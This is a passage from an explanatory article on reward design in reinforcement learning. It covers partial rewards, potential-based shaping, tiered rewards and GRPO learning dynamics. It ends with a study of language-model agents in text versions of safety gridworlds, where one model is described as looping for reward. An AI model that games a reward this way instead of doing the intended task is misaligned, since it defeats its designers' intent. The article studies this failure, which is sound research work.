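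The score helps because it is calculated from each episode's total reward, so designers don't have to add up the rewards themselves. A reward may look sensible as four numbers, but if it gives an episode spent at the water a higher return than one with plenty of eating, the score falls. Part of the improvement comes from the experiment's design, though. Muslimani and colleagues ranked the episodes by the game's own performance measure, so participants could see from the score which reward agreed better with the correct ranking. A designer without such a measure would first have to rank the episodes by hand.

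A later experiment used human judgments and a harder game, Lunar Lander, in which a craft must land on a pad. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for the game. One of the researchers had watched pairs of clips and picked the better landing in each. Six participants saw the agreement score and five didn't. Agents trained on rewards from participants who saw the score reached the pad 63% of the time on average, against 20% for the others. The standard errors are 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Even with the score, participants changed the weights 44 times on average.

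Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, try to keep halfway states out of the reward. The designer lists the objectives of a task and asks why each one matters, until only things that matter for their own sake are left. For a car journey, "avoid traffic" becomes "minimize time". The designer then finds measurable outcomes for these objectives and sets their weights by choosing between hypothetical results. In Hungry Thirsty, the designer would drop quenching thirst at the first "why", because it matters only for eating, and would arrive at [0, 0, 1, 1]. Shi and Knox allow extra shaping terms if the remaining reward gives too little to learn from, but the designer still has to choose the size of those terms.

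### The same reward with a different learner

A reward can have the right optimal policy and still train a poor agent. One participant in the study by Booth and colleagues tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1] and later submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100]. By the arithmetic above, the submitted reward makes fetching food worthwhile even at 9 steps. But when they trained agents on each reward with DDQN, a standard deep version of Q-learning, the agents were fed for about 138,000 of a million training steps under the earlier reward and about 1,000 under the submitted one.

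Booth and colleagues call a reward overfit when it works well with the algorithm and settings its designer tried but badly with others. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had tried an earlier reward that did much better than their final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. The test replaced the algorithm and settings each participant had picked, so it doesn't show that they chose badly for their own setup.

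To see how common such reversals are, Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 rewards, with ten agents for each reward and setting. They ranked the rewards by how many steps the agents were fed during training, then changed the discount factor or the step size α and ranked them again. Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if the order is the same, 0 if the rankings are unrelated, and −1 if the order is reversed.

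| Settings compared | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 | 0.07 |
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.5 | 0.04 |
| γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5 | 0.12 |
| α = 0.25 and α = 0.05 | 0.11 |

A τ of 0.07 means that the two settings agree on which of two randomly picked rewards is better only about 53 or 54 times in 100. A designer who finds a good reward at one discount factor therefore learns very little about how it will do at another.

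Some of the disagreement is probably noise. Ten agents per reward is few for a game with random layouts and random thirst, and errors in both rankings push τ toward zero. Booth and colleagues reran the most extreme cases 1,000 times, and the differences remained. Under [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], for example, agents were fed for about 12,600 of 400,000 training steps with γ = 0.99 and about 94,300 with γ = 0.8. The agents with γ = 0.99 were slow to learn a policy that the reward did favour. They can't have preferred to stay at the water, because this reward gives nothing extra for quenched thirst while the agent is hungry.

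The comparison between algorithms used 107 rewards written by participants, and most of the algorithms' rankings of these rewards were close to unrelated too. The most similar rankings were those for PPO and A2C, two policy-gradient methods, with a τ of 0.25. Both did best with [0, 0, 1, 1], the reward that almost every participant had decided to change.

### The case for paying for water

Singh, Lewis and Barto reached a different conclusion from the same game. They tested 3,240 rewards on the 6×6 board to find the one whose Q-learning agents ate most over a lifetime of 75,000 steps without a restart. The best was [−0.05, −0.01, 1.0, 0.5], which is higher for "hungry only" than for "hungry and thirsty". It beat every reward that depended on hunger alone.

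Such rewards help partly because they include negative values. If the entries in a Q-table start near zero and most steps bring a small loss, actions the agent has tried soon look worse than ones it hasn't, so it explores. Singh and colleagues suggest that a reward for eating and zero for everything else did very poorly because it lacked this effect. But the best reward also beat rewards that penalized hunger but didn't depend on thirst, so making the reward depend on thirst also helped. An agent that gets a slightly better reward after drinking can learn to drink before it has connected water with food.

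The winning reward also avoids the trap. Its value for "hungry only" is 0.04 higher than for "hungry and thirsty" but still negative, so an agent that stays at the water loses 0.01 per step. By the same calculation as before, a trip to food 9 steps away gains about 1.9 compared with staying, and a trip of 16 steps gains about 0.7. The participant's reward of [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0] has a gap of 0.55 between the same two conditions, which makes both trips worse than staying.

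Singh and colleagues found that performance peaked when this gap was 0.04, and that only a narrow range of gaps did better than ignoring thirst. Some rewards kept the agent's thirst quenched far more of the time than the best reward did, but they made not being thirsty so rewarding that the agent didn't eat often enough. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* therefore supports partial rewards, but it also contains an early report of agents settling for partial progress. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) likewise reports that a hand-crafted reward for a set of subgoals led to poor behaviour, while a reward computed by the paper's own method for the same subgoals did not.

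The benefit of rewarding the agent for not being thirsty may also depend on training conditions. In Booth and colleagues' search, the best reward for Q-learning at γ = 0.99 was [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], which ignores thirst. At γ = 0.5 it was [−1, −1, 0, 1], which ignores thirst only while the agent is hungry. Their agents trained in 200-step episodes and for more steps in total, so they may have needed that reward less.

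*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) describes another of the group's games, where the case for a halfway reward is stronger. The agent moves around a grid with two boxes that it can open to get food. In one version, the boxes stay empty for the first 10,000 steps of the agent's life, so a reward for eating alone can't teach it anything useful about boxes during that time. The best reward penalized hunger slightly less at the moment the agent opened a box. Agents trained on it learned to open boxes while the boxes were still empty, and could eat regularly as soon as food appeared. Here too, some rewards encouraged opening boxes too strongly, and agents trained on them kept both boxes open more of the time without stopping to eat.

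Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, give a more general reason for such rewards. An agent that plans only a few steps ahead can't take account of food beyond that distance, however large the reward for it, but a reward for something nearer can lead it to the food. Such rewards can similarly help agents with a wrong model of their surroundings. Sorg and colleagues argue that the best reward for these limited agents often differs from one that expresses what the designer wants, and may lead to different behaviour from what the designer's own reward would eventually produce.

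A reward can therefore fail Booth and colleagues' test and still be the best choice for a particular agent. Value iteration shows how an agent that can find the optimal policy would behave under a reward, while Singh and colleagues measured what a particular learner achieved in a limited lifetime. A designer who will only use that learner might reasonably prefer the second measure. But a better algorithm or a longer training run could later lead the agent to the reward's optimal policy, which may be to stay at the water.

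Booth and colleagues recommend defining two rewards. The first states the task and is used to judge the results. The second is a setting of the learning algorithm, like the step size, which the designer can adjust to speed up training. In Hungry Thirsty, [0, 0, 1, 1] would still define the task whatever reward the designer gave for water during training, and an agent that drank for all 200 steps would score zero on it.

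## Partial rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Booth and colleagues recommend a separate task reward, which shows when an agent has learned only to drink, but drinking may still be the best policy under the training reward. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell described a kind of partial reward that prevents this, because adding it doesn't change which policies are optimal.

### Paying for changes in potential

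The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is usually higher for states nearer the goal. On each move from s to s′, the agent receives the original reward plus

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

with the same γ as in the agent's return. Ng and colleagues proved that adding F preserves the optimal policies whatever potentials the designer chooses. This is potential-based shaping.

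In the corridor, a nonzero potential at one cell is enough to make going to the goal better than looping. Let Φ be 1 at cell 3 and 0 everywhere else, with γ = 0.99 and a goal reward of 10. Entering cell 3 then gives a reward of 0.99, and leaving it in either direction gives −1. From cell 3, going to the goal is worth −1 + 0.99 × 10 = 8.9. Each loop gives −1 and then 0.99 a step later, for a discounted total of −1 + 0.99² = −0.0199. Looping forever is therefore worth −1, compared with 49.7 when every entry to cell 3 gave a plain reward of 1.

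Without any partial reward, the two routes would be worth 9.9 and 0. Shaping lowers both values by 1, the potential of the cell where the agent started. If the agent starts from cell 1, where the potential is 0, shaping changes neither value.

### Why the payments cancel

The proof adds up the payments along a route. Over the first three moves, with discounting, they come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

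Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. After n moves the total is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). The first term approaches zero if play never ends, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. It is also zero if the episode ends in a state with zero potential. In both cases the total is −Φ(s₀) for every route from s₀, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

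The sum doesn't involve the transition probabilities, so the result holds whatever they are, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) points out. A designer can use it on a slippery floor without knowing how slippery the floor is.

Klassen gives another proof, which subtracts Φ(s) from both sides of the Bellman equation to get the Bellman equation of the shaped game. An action's optimal value in the shaped game is therefore q∗(s, a) − Φ(s). This shifts the values of all actions in a state by the same amount, so the best action stays the same. The same identity holds for the values of any policy, so a nearly optimal policy is still within the same margin of optimal after shaping.

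In Klassen's row of four positions, where the designer added 3 for each step in the right direction, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 would remove the fault. A step forward still gives 2, but a step back now gives −4, so a round trip loses 2, as it did before the designer added anything.

Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explains that some moves in a loop may earn a positive shaping reward, but no policy can raise its total by looping. This corrects the common statement that a loop earns no shaping reward.

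The same method can reward drinking in the Hungry Thirsty game. Suppose the designer keeps [0, 0, 1, 1] as the reward and adds a potential of 1 for every state in which the agent isn't thirsty. With γ = 0.99, the agent receives an extra 0.99 for quenching its thirst, −1 for becoming thirsty again, and −0.01 for each step in between. This gives it an early signal that drinking is useful, but it can't accumulate the extra reward by staying at the water.

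### The sense in which no other form is safe

Ng and colleagues also proved that any shaping reward without the potential form makes a wrong policy optimal for some transitions and original rewards.

To see why, suppose a shaping reward isn't potential-based. Then in some game, two routes from the same state to the end of an episode must collect different discounted totals of it. (If all routes from each state collected the same total, the negative of that total would serve as the potential.) Call the difference d, and suppose that under the original rewards, the route with the smaller shaping total has a return d/2 higher than the other. Adding the shaping reward puts the other route ahead by d/2, which changes the optimal policy.

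A partial reward that isn't potential-based can still be safe in a particular game. The original corridor bonus of 1 per entry wasn't potential-based, but at γ = 0.9 the optimal policy still led to the goal. A designer who knows the transitions and rewards can check a particular bonus by computing the optimal policy. Without that knowledge, only potential-based rewards are certain to be safe.

The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* trace the sufficiency result to Porteus in 1975. They add that the 1999 proof of necessity assumed complete transition dynamics and that a 2022 paper reached a similar conclusion under weaker assumptions.

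### Episodes that end

The leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ) can change the optimal policy when an episode ends in a state whose potential isn't zero, because the agent keeps a bonus or penalty that should have cancelled out. In the corridor, a potential of −12 at cell 5 would reduce the reward for entering it from 10 to 10 − 0.99 × 12 = −1.88, and the optimal policy would be to stay away from the goal. Setting the potential to zero in every terminal state prevents this.

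A time limit can have the same effect. If cell 3 has a potential of 15, the episode ends after 100 steps and there is no discounting, an agent that goes from cell 1 to the goal gets a return of 10, because it gives back the 15 when it leaves cell 3. An agent standing on cell 3 when time runs out keeps the 15, so the best policy never reaches the goal. With the potential of 1 used earlier, the agent could keep only 1, and reaching the goal would still be best. Discounting also helps, because at γ = 0.99 the 15 kept at the end is worth only about 5.5, less than the 9.70 for reaching the goal.

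Forbes and colleagues credit the standard fix to Grześ (2017), who set the potential to zero at the last step of the episode, wherever the agent is. The final step then subtracts whatever potential the agent still has. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, also require a zero potential when a time limit cuts training off. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, keep the ordinary potential at the time limit because the last state isn't terminal. Their limit is 324 steps and γ is 0.99, so the discounted potential left over at the limit is at most about 4% of the largest potential. Their choice seems reasonable for long episodes but would be risky with short ones or little discounting.

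Some designers deliberately break this rule, as in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023), which leaves nonzero potentials where episodes end. If the shaping rewards cancel, every episode has the same return until the agent first reaches the goal, so the agent can't learn from the returns which episode came closer. With a nonzero final potential, part of the shaping reward remains and the agent can compare those episodes. The aim is faster learning, though the optimal policy may change.

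### Payments that depend on the past

A bonus for only the first entry to cell 3 depends on the past, so the state must include a marker that turns on at that entry. The potential can then be 1 when the marker is on and 0 otherwise, and the theorem applies to the game with this larger state. The agent gets 0.99 on its first entry, loses 0.01 on each later step before the last, and loses 1 on the move that ends the episode. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the argument to potentials that depend on all the states visited so far, in order.

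Other bonuses, such as those for seeing something unexpected, are harder to write as potentials. Forbes and colleagues give these bonuses as usual until the last step, then subtract their discounted total. The amount subtracted can be large because it has to make up for discounting over the episode. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 on step 2 requires subtracting about 2.68 on step 100. This can temporarily teach an agent that states late in an episode are bad. Forbes and colleagues reduce the problem by subtracting the average bonus from each one. Their proof requires each bonus to be independent of what the agent does afterwards.

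Potentials that depend on the action need another correction. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) notes that such a potential must be removed from the final action values, since it can differ between actions in the same state. The paper also reports that one group published a method for converting any ordinary reward into potential form, and that another group later showed the conversion can change the optimal policy. According to Forbes and colleagues, the conversion preserves the optimal choice for the first action of an episode but not for later ones.

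The potential may change during training, as long as each partial reward uses the old potential for the state the agent leaves and the new one for the state it enters. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this to keep improving potentials from a model trained on images and text. Errors in the model's estimates of which states are close to the goal do not change the optimal policies if terminal states have zero potential.

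### Shaping as a set of starting values

For Q-learning, potential-based shaping amounts to a choice of starting values. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares two learners that go through the same moves. One receives the shaping payments. The other receives only the original reward, but starts with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s. The first learner's correction is proportional to

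r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

and regrouping the terms gives

r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

which is the second learner's correction. The two tables therefore change by the same amounts and always differ by Φ(s).

In the repaired corridor with a step size of 0.5, the shaped learner receives a reward of 0.99 for the first move, from cell 2 to cell 3, and raises its entry for "right from cell 2" from 0 to 0.495. The other learner receives no reward for the move, but its entries for cell 3 start at 1, so its new estimate for the move is also 0.99 and it raises its entry by the same amount. On the next move, to cell 4, both learners lower their entry for "right from cell 3" by 0.5.

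The two also behave alike if they choose actions by comparing the entries within a state, as ε-greedy learners do, because adding the same number to each entry doesn't change the comparison. Bahrpeyma warns against extending the equivalence to neural networks or to arbitrary learning rules. The equivalence also fails if the potential changes during training, although the optimal policies remain unchanged.

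Wiewiora concludes that a designer with a table of states can set the table's starting values and leave the reward unchanged. This also explains the theorem intuitively, because Q-learning converges to the same values from any starting table as long as it keeps exploring. A University of Queensland textbook gives the same condition for learning with potential-based shaping.

Starting values can greatly affect how long learning takes. Wiewiora notes that if they are too low, the number of steps needed to first reach the goal may grow exponentially with the size of the game. With optimistic starting values and no randomness in the moves, the number grows only polynomially.

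### A perfect potential with the wrong starting values

Ng and colleagues suggested that the optimal value of each state makes an especially good potential. In the corridor at γ = 0.99, this potential is 9.70, 9.80, 9.90 and 10 for cells 1 to 4, and 0 for the goal. Every step to the right, including the last, then has a shaped reward of 0, and every step to the left has a negative one, so a learner only has to find the actions whose shaped reward isn't negative.

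Müller and Kudenko tried such a potential on a 25×25 grid, using Q-learning with a random move 5% of the time. When all the Q-table entries started at 1 or at −1, the agent did not converge within 100,000 steps. When they started at 0, it converged quickly, but its results took a long time to settle. A slightly pessimistic start, 0.01 from zero, also fixed the slow settling.

Starting the value estimates at 1 is too high because each action's estimate falls when the agent tries it, so the agent has to work through all the actions, possibly several times. Starting at −1 is too low because the estimate rises for almost any action the agent tries. With γ = 0.95, for example, a wrong move with a shaped reward of −0.02 gets a new estimate of −0.02 − 0.95 = −0.97, which is higher than −1, so a greedy agent repeats it.

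Müller and Kudenko's remedy is to add a constant to all the nonterminal potentials. This leaves their order unchanged but alters the payments by

b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r

per step, where Q₀ is the starting value of the table and r is the original reward for an ordinary step. When r is 0, the constant works out at −Q₀. By Wiewiora's equivalence, the shift simply cancels the bad starting value.

An experiment tested this on a grid with a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing elsewhere, using potentials based on the true distance to the goal. For each starting value (−1, 0 and 1), only the matching shift led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps. The unmatched runs didn't improve, even though the potential contained all the information needed to find the route.

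In a second version, every step gave a reward of −1, which requires b = 1 when the table starts at zero. With γ = 0.95, this lowers every nonterminal potential by 20. The agent then receives a large extra reward when an episode ends, even if it runs out of time, because Müller and Kudenko also set the potential to zero at the time limit of 250 steps. Some runs converged very quickly, while others got stuck moving back and forth into the cell where time had once run out. With only five runs per setting, the share that got stuck is uncertain, but the cause is clear enough. The extra reward made running out of time attractive to an agent that hadn't yet found the goal, although it never made this the best policy.

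A shift also affects agents that don't store their values in a table. Müller and Kudenko trained a deep version of Q-learning on Mountain Car, where a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley and each step carries a penalty of 1. The agent solved the task reliably only with shifts of b = 0 and b = 1, and it did best with b = 1, which offsets the step penalty.

### Optimal policies and learning speed

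Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared potentials on two 9×9 MiniGrid games. In one, a wall with a single opening separates the agent from the goal. In the other, a strip of lava replaces the wall, and stepping into it ends the episode with no reward. The agent sees only a 7×7 or 5×5 patch of the grid in front of it and has no memory. One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal and the other used the length of the shortest path around obstacles, both scaled to be −1 at the start and 0 at the goal. The researchers trained ten agents for each condition with PPO. The table gives the average success rate over all of training.

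| Game and view | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7×7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Lava, 5×5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Wall, 7×7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Wall, 5×5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

The shortest-path potential helped a good deal with lava, where unshaped agents often failed to find the opening. The straight-line potential, which ignores obstacles, didn't help anywhere, and it slowed learning in the wall game with the small view. The lowest figure in the last column is low because three of its ten runs never learned the game and went round in loops until time ran out. According to the statistical test, the difference from no shaping could be chance, but no unshaped run failed this way.

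Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected a side effect of negative potentials. When Φ is below zero, an agent that stays still receives a reward of (1 − γ) times the size of the potential on every step. In the failed runs, the agent collected more undiscounted reward in episodes that ran out of time (at least 2.51) than in episodes that reached the goal (at most 2.14). They then shifted the potential by 1 so that waiting earned a negative reward, but two of ten new runs still failed, and the cause remains unknown.

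Shaping can also encourage an agent to step into lava early in training, a side effect of the same rule that keeps the best policy unchanged. Lava ends the episode, so its potential must be zero, while every ordinary cell has a negative potential. Under the straight-line potential, stepping into lava halfway to the goal therefore earns a shaping reward of about 0.5, compared with about 0.12 for the best step forward. Shaping rewards add up to the same total over an episode whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so dying is never optimal, but an agent early in training responds to the immediate reward. With the larger view, 53% of episodes in the first 500,000 steps ended in lava, compared with 23% without shaping, a difference that would matter a great deal for a real robot.

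The experiment also included a bonus that rewarded reductions in straight-line distance but did not penalize increases. None of the 20 agents trained with it learned either game, and in testing they looped in almost every episode. With the larger view, the same distances in potential form gave success rates of 0.90 in the wall game and 0.45 in the lava game. Randløv and Alstrøm's first bicycle reward also rewarded progress without penalizing its reversal.

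A bad potential can waste a lot of training. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) argue that the damage is limited because the optimal policy doesn't change. This is less reassuring when the training budget is fixed, because training may end before the agent finds that policy.

Shaping with a potential also cannot correct a mistake in the original reward, because by Ng and colleagues' theorem it leaves the best policies unchanged. In the boat race, going back and forth would still tie with driving laps, whatever potential the designer added.

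### Paying once for a milestone

A simpler way to stop loops is to reward a milestone only once per episode. The state still needs a marker showing whether the milestone has been rewarded, but the designer doesn't have to choose potentials or subtract any reward later.

A one-time bonus can still outweigh the extra steps of a detour. Suppose the goal is worth 10 and the direct route takes 4 steps. Another route takes 8 steps and passes a milestone worth 1 on its fourth step.

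| Discount factor | Direct route | Route past the milestone |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | 7.29 | 5.51 |
| γ = 0.99 | 9.70 | 10.29 |

The detour has the higher return when the bonus is greater than 10(1 − γ⁴), the value lost by reaching the goal four steps late. At γ = 0.99 this is only 0.39, and without discounting any positive bonus is enough. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) likewise notes that one-time bonuses prevent repeated collection but can change which routes an agent prefers. In potential form, later deductions would cancel the bonus by the end, and the direct route would have the higher return, 9.70 to 9.32.

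This failure is usually milder than a loop because the agent still reaches the goal, though four steps later. The designer may even want the detour if the milestone is a key the agent needs anyway.

*ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021) gives agents one-time bonuses for partial progress and takes them back only if the agent completes the whole task. The agents follow written instructions in BabyAI, a grid world of rooms, doors and objects. For example, an agent told to put a ball next to a key gets a bonus for going to the ball, at most once per episode. If it completes the task, its bonuses are subtracted from the reward at the last step, with an adjustment for discounting, so it gains nothing from a detour to collect them. Taking the bonuses back after failures as well would also have left the optimal policies unchanged, but Mirchandani and colleagues expected this to weaken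 the signal that agents need early in training.

To prevent an agent from preferring failure, they keep each bonus below

γᴴ × r / m

where H is the time limit, r is the reward for succeeding at the last possible moment, and m is the number of different subtasks. Even an agent that collects every bonus and fails then gets less than one that barely succeeds.

The bound compares single episodes, but in a game with chance, a policy produces a mixture of successful and failed episodes. Suppose one policy succeeds half the time and collects no bonuses when it fails, while another succeeds 49% of the time and collects a bonus in every failure. The second has the higher return if the bonus exceeds about 2% of the reward for success, which the bound may allow when there are few subtasks. A designer would need a smaller bonus to rule this out.

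In tests with three runs per method, the bonuses sped up learning on several tasks, including one in which the agent had to find a key of the right colour before opening a door. They made no difference on a set of tasks that consisted mostly of going to the right object.

### Rewarding tiers of states

In *Tiered Reward*, Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2024) assume that the designer can sort states into tiers from worst to best. They look for reward values that lead to sensible behaviour whatever the transitions are, and don't try to preserve an original reward.

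In the simplest case there are three tiers: obstacles, ordinary states and goals, with obstacles and goals ending the episode. One policy dominates another if, by every point in time, it is at least as likely to have reached a goal and no more likely to have hit an obstacle, and the two differ somewhere. A policy that no other policy dominates is Pareto-optimal. Zhou and colleagues prove that maximising the reward gives a Pareto-optimal policy if

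r(obstacle) < r(ordinary) / (1 − γ) < r(goal)

The middle quantity is the value of wandering through ordinary states forever, so hitting an obstacle must be worse than that and reaching a goal must be better. A designer could easily get this wrong. With γ = 0.9, rewards of −1 per step and −5 for lava break the rule, because wandering forever is worth −10. If the goal gives 0 and is ten steps away, the walk is worth about −6.5, so an agent next to the lava does better by stepping into it. Zhou and colleagues drew 1,000 random rewards for a small grid with lava, each ranking lava lowest and the goal highest. Under 90.5% of them, another policy dominated the optimal one.

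The guarantee does not rule out a policy that never reaches the goal. If every route to the goal carries some risk of slipping into lava, never moving can be Pareto-optimal, because no other policy avoids the lava as reliably. A reward with a severe enough penalty for lava satisfies the inequality and makes never moving the best policy.

With more tiers, the designer can also mark partial progress. All the rewards are then zero or negative, and each tier's reward must be lower than the reward of the tier above it, divided by 1 − γ. A single step in a tier then brings a larger total penalty than staying in the tier above it forever. With γ = 0.95 and an extra gap of 0.1, the rewards for six tiers, from highest to lowest, are 0, −0.1, −2.1, −42.1, −842.1 and −16,842.1. Zhou and colleagues compare the resulting policy to a ratchet, since the agent climbs to higher tiers as fast as it can and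 avoids falling back.

This protects against waiting at a halfway state when the way forward is open, but it can cause such waiting when the agent has to go back first. Suppose γ is 0.9, and the rewards are 0 at the goal, −0.1 in the middle tier and −1.1 in the lowest tier. An agent in the middle tier is next to the goal, but a wall blocks the way and the only route round it passes through the lowest tier. Staying put forever gives a return of −1, while the first step back alone gives a reward of −1.1, so the optimal policy is to stay behind the wall. The designer therefore has to arrange the tiers so that the agent can always reach the goal without dropping to a lower one, which takes some knowledge of the map.

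In the experiments, tiered rewards generally led to fast learning. One test used a grid where the agent must collect four flags in order before going to the goal, with a tier for each number of flags and one for the goal. Q-learning learned faster with the tiered reward than with a penalty of 1 per step, or with that penalty plus potential-based shaping that used the tier values as potentials. When the Q-table started at zero, learning was far slower with the added shaping than with the step penalty alone. The tier values are large negative numbers, so the agent received a positive shaping reward for every step that kept it in the same tier, and it had little reason to try anything new. Learning was still fastest with tiered rewards when all the tables started at a very high value. The comparison provides little evidence about well-chosen potentials, and Zhou and colleagues say they didn't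 set out to show that shaping is ineffective.

They also trained PPO agents from images on three MiniGrid games, with 30 runs each. Three tiers gave the fastest learning overall in an empty room, in DoorKey and in FourRooms, where walls with gaps divide the grid. Using more tiers helped in the empty room and in DoorKey, but in FourRooms results got steadily worse beyond five. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the rescaling of rewards to between −1 and 0, which makes the upper tiers almost indistinguishable. The walls may also have contributed, because the tiers in FourRooms were based on distance to the goal, ignoring walls. With more tiers, there are more places where the agent has to drop to a lower tier to get through a gap.

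## When learning stops at the partial reward

Even if going to the goal is the best policy, an agent has to find that policy before it can learn it. In the original corridor, the agent learns what cell 5 is worth only by entering it, and by then it may have collected the reward at cell 3 many times.

Suppose a Q-learning agent has learned to step back and forth between cells 2 and 3, and it moves at random 10% of the time. At cell 3 it takes an unplanned step to the right with probability 0.05. In cell 4 the best action it knows is to go back, so it needs a second unplanned step to reach the goal. It takes both steps on about one visit to cell 3 in 400, which is often enough for it to find the goal. If the goal were ten cells past cell 3, the chance would be less than one in a trillion, however large the goal reward was. An agent moving entirely at random would reach that goal on one visit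 in 20. In the longer corridor, learning to collect the partial reward therefore makes the agent extremely unlikely to find the goal.

### Learning from groups of episodes

Policy-gradient methods have a similar problem, because they reinforce only what the agent actually does in training. A common method for language models is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It plays several episodes from the same starting position and gives each one a score:

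Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − the group's average return) / (the group's standard deviation)

The update makes the actions in episodes with positive scores more likely and those in episodes with negative scores less likely. If all the returns in a group are equal, the group doesn't change the policy.

Suppose the policy reaches the goal in one episode out of 1,000, and each group has four episodes. The chance that a group contains a success is 1 − 0.999⁴, or about 0.4%. In the other 99.6% of groups, the episodes differ only in how much partial reward the agent collected, so nearly every update teaches it to collect more.

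A larger goal reward doesn't help here. Returns of 4, 4, 4 and 5 get scores of −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and 1.73. If the last return is 1,000 instead of 5, the scores are the same, because the standard deviation grows with it. Reaching the goal therefore scores no higher than earning slightly more partial reward would in another group.

A run of 200 updates with 16 groups each contains 12,800 episodes. At one success per 1,000 episodes, the agent would reach the goal about 13 times, which might be enough to learn from. But if it first learns a habit that cuts the rate to one in 100,000, it will most likely finish training without a single success.

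### How the policy narrows

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse this process mathematically. They consider a learner that picks one output from a list and gets a reward for it, with an adjustable preference for each output. In the simplest version of their model, where outputs share no features, the preference for output y grows at the rate

π(y) × [r(y) − V]

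where π(y) is the output's current probability, r(y) is its reward and V is the average reward under the current policy. An output that is better than average gains, but it gains slowly if it is rare.

In one simulation, the best output has a reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and all the others have −1. If the best output starts with a probability of 0.001 and the mediocre one with 0.1, the average reward is about −0.82. The best output's reward is 1.82 above that average and the mediocre one's is 1.62 above it, but the preference for the mediocre output grows 89 times as fast because the learner produces it 100 times as often.

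Once the learner produces the mediocre output almost every time, the average reward is close to 0.8. The best output is then only 0.2 above average, so the learner's preference for it grows even more slowly than before. Shang and colleagues prove that if the best output starts rare enough, its probability falls until the policy is almost certain to choose the mediocre one. The resulting delay grows without limit as the best output's starting probability approaches zero. Lowering the mediocre output's reward to the minimum removes this delay, although finding a very rare output still takes a long time.

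The theorem assumes the learner has exact averages over all outputs, including those it would almost never sample. A learner that relies on samples may do worse, since it can't reinforce an output that it never produces. But the delay depends on what the mediocre and best outputs have in common. Shang and colleagues show that if reinforcing the mediocre output also makes the best one more likely, it need not keep the learner from reaching the best one. A halfway state on the route to the goal is therefore likely to be safer to reward than one that leads away from it.

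### The safety games as text

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested language models on this problem by converting the games of Leike and colleagues to text and shortening the episodes from 100 steps to 50. On each step, the model receives the grid drawn in text characters, along with its last few observations and actions. The prompt identifies the symbol that represents the model and lists its four possible moves, but doesn't mention a goal or a reward.

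They first tested four models without further training, over 100 episodes each. The table shows the results for the boat race and what some simple policies would score. In Leike and colleagues' code, performance goes up by 1 for each clockwise move and down by 1 for any other move, including an attempt to move into a wall.

| Boat | Performance | Observed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Driving laps throughout | 50 | 25 |
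| Looping throughout | 0 | 25 |
| Moving at random | −25 | −31 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 48.42 | 24.07 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.66 | 9.43 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −9.06 | −19.94 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −14.00 | −18.98 |

Qwen3-235B-Thinking drove laps almost perfectly, although nobody had told it the game was a race. This fits OpenAI's expectation that knowing what games are usually about would help an agent do what the designer wants.

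Çağatan and Zhao describe GPT-5-mini as exploiting the reward. They show an episode in which it moves back and forth between two cells from step 36 to the end, and it mentions the oscillation in its written reasoning but carries on. But its average scores don't fit a policy of looping for reward. A performance of 12.66 means it completed at least one and a half laps in an average episode, and it collected less than half of the reward that looping throughout would have given. Its prompt also never mentioned the reward, so GPT-5-mini couldn't have been pursuing that reward. It may have lost track of where it was going.

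Çağatan and Zhao considered whether the models did badly because they didn't know the task. When they told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its performance rose from −9.06 to 21.96 and its observed reward from −19.94 to 6.82. It still did much worse than the Thinking model, which had no such instruction, so they conclude that stating the task doesn't remove the failure. But the instruction closed more than half of the gap between the two models. The Instruct model's observed reward also remained far below the 25 available from looping, so its remaining errors look more like poor navigation than exploitation.

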